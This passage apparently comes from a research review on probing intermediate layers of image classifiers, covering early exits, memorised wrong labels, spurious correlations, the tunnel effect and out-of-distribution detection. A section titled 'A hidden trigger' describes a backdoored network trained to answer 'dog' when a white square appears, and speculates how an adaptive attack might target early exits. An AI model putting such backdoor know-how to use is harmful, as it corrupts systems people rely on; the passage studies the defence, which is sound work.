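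Confidence is also unreliable in transformers. In *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models*, Mofakhami, Bayat and colleagues (2024) examined a vision transformer with a classifier at every layer and found that early layers were too confident even when wrong. On one plain photograph of a snake, a confidence threshold of 0.75 stopped the network at the fifth layer with the wrong answer. They replaced the confidence score with the accuracy that held-out images of similar confidence had achieved at the same layer, which makes early exits more reliable for saving computation. However, their "oracle" is the first layer that agrees with the final output, so it can't measure how many images an earlier layer classified correctly when the final output was wrong.

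In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) applied the output classifier of ViT-B/16, a widely used vision transformer, to the state at each layer and recorded the first layer where the correct class scored highest. Further training on 10,000 blurred photographs raised accuracy on new blurred ones from 64.9% to as much as 75.3%, and on average the correct class first scored highest at an earlier layer. Training on noisy photographs had a similar but weaker effect. The average includes only images for which the correct class scored highest at some layer, whether or not it stayed highest, so it doesn't show how often later layers overturn a correct answer.

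### Training the exits together with the network

Joint training produced the largest gains in the 2019 experiments. On Tiny ImageNet, the jointly trained VGG-16 reached 63.4% accuracy with early exits, compared with 58.6% for the original network. Its last internal classifier reached 63.1% when used for every image, so nearly all of the improvement came from retraining. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that the original network had discarded anything.

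The benefit may also depend on the network. In *Towards an Optimal Control Foundation of Early Exits*, Püttschneider, Fischer and colleagues (2026) trained a 110-layer ResNet jointly with its exits on Tiny ImageNet. It reached 58.3% accuracy with an exit after every block and 55.9% with one after every sixth, while other researchers had reported 62.4% for the same architecture without exits. Püttschneider and colleagues suggest that a network of limited capacity has to trade the accuracy of its output against that of its exits.

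They also proved that a nearly optimal, jointly trained network assigns every training image to its correct class after a number of exits that doesn't grow with depth. The proof assumes that, with enough depth, the training loss at exit k can fall at least as fast as βρᵏ, for some β > 0 and ρ < 1. The network's total training loss then stays below a constant J, however deep it is. If each exit's loss has weight γ in that total, an exit with loss above ε contributes more than γε, so at most J/(γε) exits can have a loss above ε.

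The proof does not cover test images, which behaved differently in the experiments. On CIFAR-10, the average test loss fell and then rose with depth, and no network had its lowest test loss at the output. Test accuracy, however, levelled off much as training accuracy did. The loss rose because deeper classifiers gave more confident wrong answers on misclassified images. A lower loss at an intermediate layer may therefore reflect less confidence in the same mistakes rather than knowledge that later layers lose.

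### Disagreement as a warning

Internal classifiers can also help detect errors without correcting them. Kaya and colleagues gave each image a confusion score, the sum of the absolute differences between the output's class probabilities and those of each internal classifier. They then rescaled the score using its mean and standard deviation on the training images. For VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, the average score was −0.29 when the output was right and 0.71 when it was wrong.

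Of the network's 4,135 errors, 228 (5.5%) had a lower confusion score than the average correct answer, while 980 (24%) had a higher output confidence. Confusion therefore seems to miss fewer errors, but the comparison doesn't control for false alarms. Correct answers had an average confidence of 0.93, close to the maximum, so a cut-off at that average probably wrongly flags fewer of them than the matching cut-off for confusion.

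The score needs no labels at test time, so it is a practical way to use the earlier layers. But a high score does not show which classifier is right, or whether any of them is. Püttschneider and colleagues plotted the differences by depth in a jointly trained ResNet and found that the internal predictions moved steadily closer to the final prediction, so most of the disagreement came from the early exits.

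### A hidden trigger

Early exits recovered far more when the network had a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants during training. Kaya and colleagues tested a VGG-16 that had been trained on CIFAR-10 to answer "dog" whenever a small white square appeared in the bottom right corner. The network classified 92% of clean images correctly. With the square added, it classified only 12% correctly and answered "dog" for 98%.

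They froze this network and attached internal classifiers. On images with the square, the fourth classifier was right 87% of the time, the fifth 76% and the sixth 38%. These classifiers all have the same form, so the later layers must have made the correct class harder to read, and the output classifier can't be the only cause of the failure. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, early exits raised accuracy on these images from 12% to 84% and cut the share labelled "dog" to 17%.

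Here the early answers were both correct and confident, which they rarely were for the errors on ordinary images. The rule also required no knowledge of the trigger or the correct labels. But the attacker had not prepared for early exits, and Kaya and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of the defence. Such an attack might train the trigger to act on the early layers as well. Each added exit also gives an attacker another answer to target. The experiment still shows that training a network to give one group of images the wrong label can change its later layers far more than its earlier ones.

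## Networks trained on wrong labels

Backdoor training gives one chosen group of images the wrong label. In a related experiment, researchers assign random labels to randomly chosen training images and train the network until it reproduces nearly all of those labels. They keep the original labels, so for each changed image they know both the right answer, which the network never received, and the wrong answer it was trained to give. If a probe fitted to the same corrupted labels still returns the right answer from some layer, that answer cannot have come from the image's own label.

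Accuracy measures different things on training and test images here. When a training image's label has been changed, the right answer competes with the wrong one the network memorised. Test images keep their true labels and the network has memorised nothing about them, so it misclassifies them only because fitting the wrong labels has distorted how it processes new images.

Random relabelling changes fewer labels than the quoted percentage. With K classes, a random label is correct with probability 1/K, so a corruption degree of p changes p(1 − 1/K) of the labels. For ten classes and 40% corruption, that is 0.4 × 0.9 = 36%. A network that fits the corrupted label set perfectly therefore matches 64% of the true labels, and only a higher score shows that a layer has recovered any of the changed ones. With 100 classes and the same corruption, the baseline is 60.4%.

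### Classifying by angle

Alain and Bengio deliberately avoided networks that had fitted random labels, because they expected probe results on them to be meaningless. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, probed such networks in eight combinations of architecture and dataset. Their probe, the Minimum Angle Subspace Classifier (MASC), works as follows:

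1. Pass the training images through the frozen network and record the activations at one layer.
2. Group the activations by corrupted label, and add the negative of each one so that every group is centred on the origin.
3. For each group, use principal component analysis to find the directions that account for 99% of the variation. They span a flat subspace through the origin.
4. For a new image with activations h, find the projection Pₖh onto the subspace of each class k, and choose the class with the smallest angle between h and Pₖh.

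The cosine of that angle is ‖Pₖh‖ / ‖h‖, so MASC picks the class whose subspace gives the longest projection of h. The table gives results at 40% label corruption for a fully connected network on MNIST (handwritten digits), a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and AlexNet, a larger convolutional network, on CIFAR-100. All accuracies are measured against the true labels.

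| Dataset | Training images: baseline | Training images: MASC | Test images: output | Test images: MASC, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 64% | over 90% | 73.3% | 96.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 64% | about 85% | 61.4% | 81.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.4% | about 60% | 20.5% | 31.4% |

On MNIST, a middle layer with 512 units gave over 90% accuracy, so MASC must have recovered the true class of at least 72% of the training images whose labels had been changed. On CIFAR-100, MASC corrected only 0.43% of the wrong labels at the layer that did best on test images, so the 60% there is not evidence of recovery. CIFAR-100 has about 500 training images per class, and a subspace fitted to 500 points in a layer with thousands of activations can pass close to all of them. MASC then probably just returns the label each image was given. Test images are a fairer trial because they were not used to fit the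 subspaces, and on those MASC gained 11 points.

### How much the probe contributes

MASC also has an advantage that does not come from the network. At 40% corruption, 64% of the images labelled "7" are real sevens and each other digit makes up 4%, so any probe that summarises the whole group will mostly describe sevens. Ketha and Ramaswamy found that above 20% corruption, MASC beat the trained network's output even when applied to a network with random weights. In most cases, MASC did better still on at least one layer of the trained network. They chose the best layer by its test accuracy, which slightly inflates MASC's results.

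Five other probes, including logistic regression and k-NN, reached broadly similar test accuracies, and no probe was consistently best. The recovery therefore doesn't depend on measuring angles.

For MNIST test images, more of the accuracy loss seems to come from the output classifier than from the later layers. MASC's accuracy on the final hidden layer stayed close to the best the network had reached during training. At 80% corruption, MASC still scored over 80% on the later layers, compared with 32% for the output, so those layers still held the information in a form that a simple probe could read.

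Ketha and Ramaswamy also used MASC to relabel the training images and then trained the network further. This helped on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but on Tiny ImageNet at 20% label corruption, MASC corrected 6% of the wrong labels and made 24% of the right ones wrong. They used a fifth of the test set, with its true labels, to choose the layer, so the procedure needs some clean data.

### The right answer comes first

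In 2018, Cohen and colleagues probed every layer of networks trained on random labels and found that the memorised labels became readable only in the last layers. Baldock and colleagues later followed groups of pictures through a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of its labels randomised. k-NN probes tended to put a mislabelled picture in its original class in the earlier layers, then switched to its assigned label in later layers.

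This is stronger evidence than their increase from 25% to 98% accuracy on 100 pictures, because they selected those pictures in a way that favoured the early layers. They called the selected group "ambiguous without their label". Mislabelled pictures typically show the opposite pattern: their prediction depth is early when they are left out of training and late when they are included. These pictures clearly look like another class, and the network connects them to their given label only in its late layers.

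Networks give true labels early in training and wrong labels later, an order that resembles the one across layers. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026), fully connected networks trained at 20% noise gave the true label for 96% of the corrupted examples after five passes through the data. At 80% noise, they did so for 83%. Memorisation began around the tenth to twelfth pass, and after 200 passes the networks reproduced 96% to 98% of the wrong labels.

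Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained a small transformer on four-digit additions, 5% of them with wrong sums, until it had memorised the wrong sums almost perfectly. They then used the logit lens to read the first digit of the answer. One layer before the last, the lens gave the correct digit for about 50% of the additions with memorised wrong sums and the wrong digit for about 10%. At the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%.

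The logit lens isn't trained on labels, so it can't have learned to produce the correct digits itself. At the last layer, however, the lens gives the model's own output, so the experiment doesn't show whether a new probe could still find the correct digit there. Du and colleagues also replaced some of the model's activations with those from before it had memorised the errors. Its recall of the wrong sums fell sharply while its performance on new sums barely changed, which suggests that the model stored the errors as small adjustments to its ordinary method of adding.

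### Where the memorising happens

If wrong labels become readable only near the end of a network, the last layers might be doing the memorising. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* by changing the layers instead of reading them. They gave 10% of the training images a wrong label and trained two ResNets and a vision transformer.

Layer rewinding restores one layer of a fully trained network to its weights from an earlier stage of training and leaves the other layers unchanged. If that layer stored the wrong labels, rewinding it should make the network stop predicting them. Rewinding the final layers had little effect, even to a stage before the network had learned most of the wrong labels. The layers where rewinding did have an effect differed between architectures, and were mostly the same ones that mattered for correctly labelled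 images.

Layer retraining resets one layer to its starting weights and trains it again on correctly labelled images only, with the rest of the network frozen. For most layers, including the last few, the network went back to giving nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, although those images were not used in the retraining. The other layers must therefore have already held the information needed to produce the wrong labels. If retraining a layer doesn't restore the wrong labels, this doesn't show that the original layer held that information, because the retrained layer may have settled on a different solution.

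Maini and colleagues then switched off individual units or channels until the network's prediction for an image changed. On average, they had to switch off 5.1 for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. The critical units were scattered over many layers.

Earlier rewinding experiments suggested that memorisation occurs in the final layers. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) reports that rewinding these layers reversed memorisation, and the survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) describes a similar result for the final convolutional layer. These results conflict with those of Maini and colleagues, but the experiments used different networks, and which layers are critical may depend on the network.

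The probe results are easier to reconcile with the rewinding results, because the two methods measure different things. A probe shows which answer is easiest to read at a given depth, and rewinding shows which weights the network needs to produce its output. If a cat image is mislabelled as a dog, early layers could make its representation slightly different from those of other cats while leaving it closest to them. Later layers could then amplify that difference until the representation is closest to those of dogs. Every probe before that point would classify the image as a cat, even though the weights needed to output "dog" are spread through the whole network.

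This account also fits the retraining result. A last layer trained only on correct labels still gave the memorised wrong answers, so the mislabelled images must have reached it already grouped with the wrong class. Replacing the output classifier is therefore not enough for memorised training images, although it was largely enough for the MNIST test images, which the network had not been trained to group with the wrong class.

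Architecture also affects when each layer's representation changes during training. Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, found that the layers of a vision transformer changed together as the network began to memorise, while those of a ResNet changed at different times.

### Finding the wrong labels

Real datasets contain labelling mistakes, and a network's layers can help find them. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, ALED, for medical images with two possible labels. ALED uses features from the final hidden layer, though the paper calls them intermediate. It projects these features onto a few directions, including the line between the two class averages, and fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to each class while limiting the effect of outliers. It flags an image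 if the other label is more than twice as likely as the given one.

In a test on chest X-rays with 5% of the labels switched, ALED used a pretrained DenseNet121 network and found 84.7% of the wrong labels. Confident learning, a standard method based on the network's predicted probabilities, found 42.3%, but its flags were correct more often, 94% of the time compared with 84% for ALED. In a separate test with a ResNet-50 and 10% wrong labels, removing the images ALED flagged and retraining cut test errors by 33.8%, compared with 6.2% for confident learning.

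The advantage shrank for networks trained from scratch, and on a small set of breast images ALED found only 7% of the errors. Chaudhry and colleagues kept the version of each network that did best on validation images. That version may not have memorised many wrong labels, so their results don't show that the final hidden layer remains useful after memorisation.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, tested exactly that case. For each training example they compute the gradient g, which records how each weight would have to change to fit the example's label better. Once the network has fitted a wrong label, g is tiny, but its pattern across the weights survives. They therefore use

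q = |g| / ‖g‖₁,

the share of the total change that falls on each weight. They compare q with the average pattern for each class, then recompute it with the label of the closest other class. If the example fits its new class better than it fitted the old one, they flag it. The method needs no clean labels and no further training.

One test used a vision transformer that had fitted 99% of the wrong labels in a version of CIFAR-10 where human annotators had mislabelled 40% of the images. Checking where the network's output disagreed with the given label caught 1% of the errors. Comparing classes in the final hidden layer caught 7%. The gradient method caught 72%, and 97% of the labels it flagged were wrong.

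Li and colleagues also measured how well different parts of the network separated wrong labels from right ones. Their score is the chance that a random wrong label looks more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over 11 noisy datasets, the final features and output probabilities scored 0.957 early in training but only 0.654 after memorisation. Also after memorisation, gradients from the last block of layers scored 0.932, and those from the last four blocks scored 0.958. Much of the lost signal was recoverable just before the final features. However, these gradients also depend on the later layers and the given label, so they do not show what an intermediate layer holds on its own and cannot be used to classify a new, unlabelled image.

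Confident learning scored 0.969, about the same as the gradient method, but required training four more networks. The gradient method was weaker on text, averaging 0.723. On images, removing the flagged examples and retraining raised test accuracy in all 22 noisy settings, by an average of 11.6 points. Removing the same number of examples at random changed accuracy by less than two points.

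## Reading every layer when the test data differ from the training data

A network trained on correct labels can still fail when the test data differ systematically from the training data. It may have learned to rely on something, such as a photograph's background, that accompanied the label in training but not in the test. Theory predicts that earlier layers help most in such cases, but the best-known experiments on the problem indicate that the failure comes mostly from the output classifier.

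### Retraining only the output classifier

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, studied Waterbirds, a set of pictures that combine photographs of birds with land or water backgrounds. The task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds, and the two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. About 95% of the 4,795 training pictures show a bird on its usual background, and the smallest group has only 56, so a network can do well in training by relying mostly on the background. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group the network classifies least accurately, reveals this reliance.

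They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it on these pictures. Its average accuracy was 98.1%, but its worst-group accuracy was 74.9%. They then froze the network and replaced its output classifier with a new linear one, fitted to the final hidden layer using held-out pictures with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell to 94.2%. The same procedure raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The task there is to recognise blond hair, and only 1% of the training pictures show blond men.

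A new probe on the final hidden layer therefore recovered most of what the output had missed. In another test, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on pictures in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%, but rose to 94% when they replaced the backgrounds in the test pictures with plain grey. A network trained on grey backgrounds reached 95.5%. The first network could therefore recognise the birds almost as well, even though it could have classified every training picture by the background alone. Its earlier training on ImageNet, which includes many kinds of bird, probably helped.

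Retraining the output classifier doesn't always work. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and something harder to recognise in the bottom half. When the top half always agreed with the label in training, the networks relied on it completely and scored 0% on images where the halves conflicted. A new linear classifier could still classify the bottom half accurately if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it showed a car or a truck. The researchers didn't probe earlier layers, so it's unclear whether the networks lost the difference between cars and trucks in later layers or never learned it.

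Tests of shape and texture also gave a mixed result. On pictures where the two conflict, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 followed the shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its output classifier on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, compared with 81.4% for a network trained entirely on such images.

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used the same retraining to compare ordinary networks with networks trained to perform well on the worst group. The final hidden layers were about equally useful in both kinds of network. The choice of architecture and pretraining had a large effect on how useful those layers were.

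### Probes on every layer

Kirichenko and colleagues compared the final hidden layer with the output but not with earlier layers. Uselis and Oh (2025) made that comparison in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*. They froze publicly available networks and fitted a linear probe, which they call an Intermediate Layer Classifier, to each layer. They tested the probes under changes in group proportions and style, misleading colours and image corruption.

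They trained the probes either only on the network's original training data, with its misleading pattern intact, or on examples of the shifted data. For the group datasets, the shifted examples were held-out pictures with equal numbers from each group. The table gives worst-group accuracies for ResNets. MultiCelebA is a version of CelebA with more than one misleading feature.

| Dataset | Original data: final hidden layer | Original data: best intermediate layer | Balanced data: final hidden layer | Balanced data: best intermediate layer |
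|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4% | 87.1% | 92.9% | 93.0% |
| CelebA | 56.0% | 82.0% | 88.6% | 89.7% |
| MultiCelebA | 20.8% | 46.0% | 76.4% | 79.6% |

With only the original training data, the intermediate layers did far better. On Waterbirds and CelebA they also slightly outperformed Just Train Twice, a method that trains a second network with extra weight on the examples the first one got wrong. Another method, Correct-N-Contrast, did better still, with 88.5% and 88.8%, but it requires training a specialised network.

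With balanced data, the advantage on Waterbirds disappears. In a separate measurement, where Uselis and Oh chose the layer by its test accuracy, the figures were 94.0% and 93.9%. The final hidden layer therefore still contains what a linear probe needs to recognise the birds, but a probe fitted there does worse when the backgrounds in the training pictures indicate the answer. On CelebA, the gap shrinks from 26 points to about one, so nearly all of it comes from fitting the probe on unbalanced data. The remaining three-point gap on MultiCelebA may reflect information that the last layers made harder to read.

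### What it takes to choose the layer

The results for the original training data still depend on shifted data, because Uselis and Oh used a shifted validation set to choose the layer and the probe's settings. According to the table, using those images and their group labels to retrain the output classifier instead works better on all three datasets. On Waterbirds, it gives 92.9%, compared with 87.1% for choosing the best layer.

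Intermediate layers might be more useful when shifted examples are scarce. When Uselis and Oh trained the probes on 3% or less of the held-out data, the best intermediate layer beat the final hidden layer by 5.7 points on Waterbirds, 3.4 on CelebA and 27.0 on MultiCelebA. But they used the rest of the held-out data to choose the layer and settings, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when only a few shifted examples exist.

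A fixed rule for choosing the layer would avoid much of this problem. The second-to-last hidden layer did better than the last on all three group datasets, and on Waterbirds it reached 86.7% with the original training data, almost as high as the best choice. On CelebA, the fifth of eight layers reached 80.6%. No single layer was best everywhere, and even for the same type of image corruption, the best layer often differed between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

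Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, selected features from every layer and retrained a classifier on them. They report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks and argue that networks sometimes discard key attributes towards the last layer.

### Sensitivity or memorisation?

To explain their results, Uselis and Oh measured how far test images lie from training images of the same group at each layer. Their sensitivity score for layer l is

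sensₗ = | 1 − dₗ(train, test) / dₗ(train, train) |,

where dₗ is the average squared distance between pairs of representations. If two training images of blond men are 10 units apart on average, and a training image and a test image are 13 apart, the score is 0.3. A score of zero means that the test images are as far from the training images as those are from one another.

For the rare groups in CelebA and MultiCelebA, the score was much higher at the final hidden layer than at intermediate layers. Uselis and Oh conclude from this that intermediate layers are less sensitive to distribution shift. But the training and test pictures of blond men are of the same kind. The main difference is that the network was trained on the former, so the score may largely measure memorisation, which Uselis and Oh also mention as a possible cause.

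Memorisation would explain the pattern in the table. If the network has memorised its 56 training pictures from the rarest Waterbirds group, its final hidden layer already places them with the correct class. A probe fitted to those pictures then makes few of the errors that would push it to rely on the bird. It would make those errors on held-out pictures, which the network has not memorised. Consistent with this, Kirichenko and colleagues found that retraining the output classifier on held-out data worked significantly better than reusing the training data.

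### Colours, noise and style

In some networks the later layers do seem to make the answer harder to read. In Colored MNIST, which resembles the earlier theoretical example of shape and colour, the task is to say whether a handwritten digit is at least 5. In the training data, the digit's colour predicts the label better than the digit does, but in the test data colour and label are unrelated. Even when Uselis and Oh trained the probes on plenty of shifted data, the probe on the best intermediate layer of a ResNet beat the one on the final hidden layer by 16.8 points. In a vision transformer the difference was only 1.1 points.

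They also used CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, which contain the usual test images with noise, blur and other corruptions. With ample corrupted images for training the probes, a ResNet's best intermediate layer beat the final layer by 6.3 points on CIFAR-10-C and 1.6 on CIFAR-100-C. For vision transformers, the differences were 1.3 and −0.2 points, so using intermediate layers had almost no benefit.

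On CIFAR-10-C, the best intermediate layer of a ResNet had 4,096 activations and the final hidden layer had 512. This difference in size doesn't fully explain the intermediate layer's higher accuracy, because that layer still led by 74.6% to 69.9% when Uselis and Oh reduced every layer to 512 numbers. A more powerful probe, with a hidden layer of its own, raised the accuracy from the final hidden layer by less than one point, to 71.0%, while a linear probe on the best intermediate layer reached 75.7%. This is good evidence that the later layers of this network made useful information harder to extract, and not just for linear probes.

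With probes trained only on clean images, the best intermediate layer improved accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by about 2 to 5 points, depending on the network. On CIFAR-100-C, it improved accuracy by 3 points for a ResNet and 1 point for a vision transformer.

The gains were smaller for changes of style. Intermediate layers gained about 2 points on silhouettes and on pictures with conflicting shapes and textures. They gained 0.9 points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks find difficult, and 0.3 on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. Uselis and Oh chose the layer for these datasets using the test images themselves, so luck in that choice could account for the smallest gains.

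Corruption also makes it harder to choose a layer for each image. Mehra and colleagues found that the gap between oracle accuracy and the accuracy of practical exit rules was 5 points wider on corrupted images than on clean ones, mainly because the classifiers' confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. Training on randomly altered mixtures of each image reduced the problem but did not remove it.

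### The tunnel effect

In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) argue more generally that large image classifiers split into two parts during training. The early layers, called the extractor, arrange the images so that a linear probe can separate the classes. The remaining layers, called the tunnel, compress this arrangement and add little accuracy.

By definition, the tunnel starts at the layer where a linear probe first reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy. In a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, this was layer 7 of 19. In a ResNet-34, it was layer 20 of 34 for CIFAR-10 and layer 29 for CIFAR-100, which has more classes. Adding layers to a simple fully connected network lengthened the tunnel, while the extractor (the layers before the tunnel) stayed about the same length.

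One measure of compression is the number of directions in which a layer's representations vary at least a thousandth as much as in the main direction. In the tunnel, this number fell to roughly the number of classes, much as in neural collapse, and it began falling within the first 75 training steps. Resetting the tunnel's weights to their starting values still made the network much less accurate, although shorter networks trained from scratch performed about as well as the full one.

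Masarczyk and colleagues then tested how compression affects classes the network had not been trained on. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and fitted linear probes to images from ten classes of CIFAR-100. In most cases, accuracy was highest just before the tunnel and fell within it. This shift differs from the one in Waterbirds, where the classes stay the same, and it tests whether a layer keeps distinctions the network was not trained to make.

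The loss can be large. In one experiment, a VGG-19 was trained on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, which caused it to forget much of what it had learned about the first five. A new linear classifier recovered 74.4% accuracy on the first five classes when fitted to the extractor's output, but only 56.1% when fitted to the tunnel's output. Both classifiers learned from the same task, so the tunnel must have made the first five classes harder to separate.

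### Training that keeps the tunnel short

CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, and the networks above learned at most 100 classes. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) checked whether the effect extends to other conditions. They trained 64 networks, mostly on 100 ImageNet classes, and fitted 8,604 linear probes to their layers. They evaluated each network on eight datasets other than the one it was trained on.

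Their main measure is the share of accuracy retained,

r = 100 × aₚ / aₘ,

where aₚ is the accuracy of a probe on the final hidden layer and aₘ is the accuracy at the best layer. Because aₘ is the highest of many test results, r cannot exceed 100% and will usually fall slightly short of it by chance. Harun and colleagues therefore sensibly treat anything from 95% up as no tunnel. Averaged over the eight datasets, four networks met that standard, while 39 retained less than 80%.

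The table shows how the average share retained changed when they altered one aspect of the design or compared two similar networks.

| Comparison | Share retained |
|---|---|
| Training without, then with, random cropping and flipping | 64.3% → 78.4% |
| VGG-type network with 11, then 17, layers | 89.2% → 69.4% |
| Shrinking images early in the network, then only later | 64.9% → 84.4% |
| VGG-type network, then ResNet-18, which has larger first filters | 76.7% → 66.7% |

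The number of training classes had the strongest influence on the tunnel effect. When Harun and colleagues kept the training set at 10,000 images but divided it among more classes, the effect became much weaker. Adding more images per class weakened it relatively little. Higher image resolution also weakened it. In one 17-layer network, the tunnel began at layer 9 with images 32 pixels wide and at layer 13 with images 224 pixels wide.

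They also examined eight widely used networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Most had no tunnel, and the two ResNet-50s had only a weak one. They therefore revised the hypothesis, proposing that the extractor grows with the diversity of the training data and can occupy the whole network. That fits the results of Uselis and Oh, who found that intermediate layers gained most in ResNets trained on a few classes and least on the ImageNet variants.

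Harun and colleagues also repeated the forgetting experiment with a ResNet-18 and two sets of 50 ImageNet classes, and this time the tunnel helped. With small images, a new classifier recovered 51.4% accuracy on the first set using the representation after the tunnel, compared with 45.6% using the extractor's output. With larger images, the figures were 57.2% and 52.5%. Late layers therefore do not always cause the loss that Masarczyk and colleagues found on CIFAR-10.

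### Inside the layers of a transformer

In an image transformer, each token represents a small patch of the image. An attention step moves information between the tokens. A feedforward network then expands each token's state into a longer list of numbers, applies a non-linear function and compresses the result to the original length. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes at eight points in every layer of 15 vision models.

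To test distribution shift under controlled conditions, they trained the probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on five types of corruption at three strengths. As the corruption grew stronger, the best point in the network moved to an earlier layer and outperformed the final state by a wider margin. They picked that point by its test accuracy, which inflates the margin, but luck alone would not explain why the best point kept moving earlier.

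*Layer by layer, module by module*, an earlier paper by Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), identified the difference between pretraining data and new data as the main reason deeper layers do worse. In the later study, fine-tuning a model on the new data removed this pattern, and probe accuracy rose steadily towards the final layers.

The useful information is often still present inside the last layer. Odonnat and colleagues compared the final state with the expanded list in the last layer's feedforward network across 270 combinations of model and dataset. The expanded list gave better accuracy in 63.7% of them and, on average, recovered 42% of the gain available from the best point anywhere in the model. Reading the ordinary state of the best layer recovered only 32%, even when the test labels were used to choose that layer. Part of the expanded list's advantage may come from its length,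 which gives a linear probe more features to use.

Gains were smaller in models that had seen more data. Reading from the best point cut the error by an average of 15.7% in the standard vision transformers (ViT) and by 7.6% in DINOv3, which had the most pretraining. On images with speckle noise, for example, it raised accuracy from 74.5% to 78.0% in a ViT with 307 million parameters, but only from 88.4% to 88.9% in a DINOv3 model of the same size. The models also differ in their design and training objectives, so Odonnat and colleagues do not claim that the amount of data caused the difference. Model size had no significant effect on the gains.

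### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Earlier layers can also help a system detect that an input is unlike its training data, so that it can decline to answer. Detecting such inputs doesn't require knowing their correct labels. Researchers usually report the AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random familiar input as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing gives 50%. They also report the false-positive rate, the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

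In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) built a detector from several layers of a frozen classifier. For each layer they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses the activations as a few active features out of many. At each layer, the detector compares the input's features with the average for the class that the classifier predicts, and it then averages the similarities across layers. On a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, its average AUROC for images of unfamiliar kinds was 92.4%, compared with 89.4% for the best of seven other methods. On a ResNet-50, its lead was only 0.3 points.

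The most useful layer depended on the images. Earlier layers were better at detecting corrupted photographs and close-ups of textures, while the final layer was best for ImageNet-R and NINCO, a set of objects outside the ImageNet classes. In a two-dimensional plot, corrupted photographs formed separate clusters at layers 4 and 7 but largely overlapped with clean photographs at the final layer.

This seems to contradict Uselis and Oh, who found that corruption usually changed the activations of the final hidden layer more than those of intermediate layers, but both findings can be true. If a blurred picture of a cat is represented at the final layer like an ordinary dog, its representation has changed a great deal but doesn't look unusual. An earlier layer's representation may change less and still show clearly that the picture is blurred.

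However, a single intermediate layer is rarely the best at detecting unfamiliar images. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) compared layers in seven types of vision model, including CLIP, which learned to match images with text. Most models detected unfamiliar images best at or near the final layer. Averaging the scores of several layers helped CLIP most and made little difference to vision transformers trained on labelled images. In some larger models, including too many layers in the average made detection worse.

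The method chooses which layers to combine without using unfamiliar images or labels. It tries combinations that include the final layer, scores a set of familiar images with each, and picks the combination whose scores have the lowest entropy, meaning that they cluster most tightly. For one version of CLIP, this reduced the average false-positive rate from 45.6% to 29.0%. For another, the average fell from 42.3% to 30.7%, but on one set of scenes the rate rose from 37.4% to 45.6%. Low entropy is an imperfect guide, since a detector that gave every image the same score would have the lowest possible entropy but couldn't tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

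Later work also finds that the best layers vary between models. *Not All Layers Are Equal* (2026) reports that one version of CLIP often relied on early and middle layers, especially for textures, while another relied more on late ones. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026) examined two medical models and found that adding layers steadily improved detection in one but eventually harmed it in the other.

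*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) compared detection under 15 types of corruption. Noise did more damage to deeper layers, while motion blur and brightness changes did more damage to earlier ones. Combining layers gave better average results than any single layer, and those results varied less across corruptions. *Prototype Fusion* (Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues, 2026) also combined several layers and improved AUROC by up to 4.4%.

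Combining layers can also help detect unusual images that look ordinary at each layer. *MM++* (2026) joins the representations from several layers into one vector and measures how far it lies from each class, accounting for how the layers normally vary together. An image can then stand out because its combination of representations is unlike anything in the training data, which averaging separate scores for each layer would miss.

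## Surveys of many pretrained models and tasks

Developers train most large models on one general task, such as predicting the next word. People then use the models' activations for other tasks, such as sorting customer complaints by topic. These tasks may depend on distinctions that mattered little in training, as in the cases where intermediate layers helped under distribution shift. Several surveys have tested how often intermediate layers help across many models and tasks.

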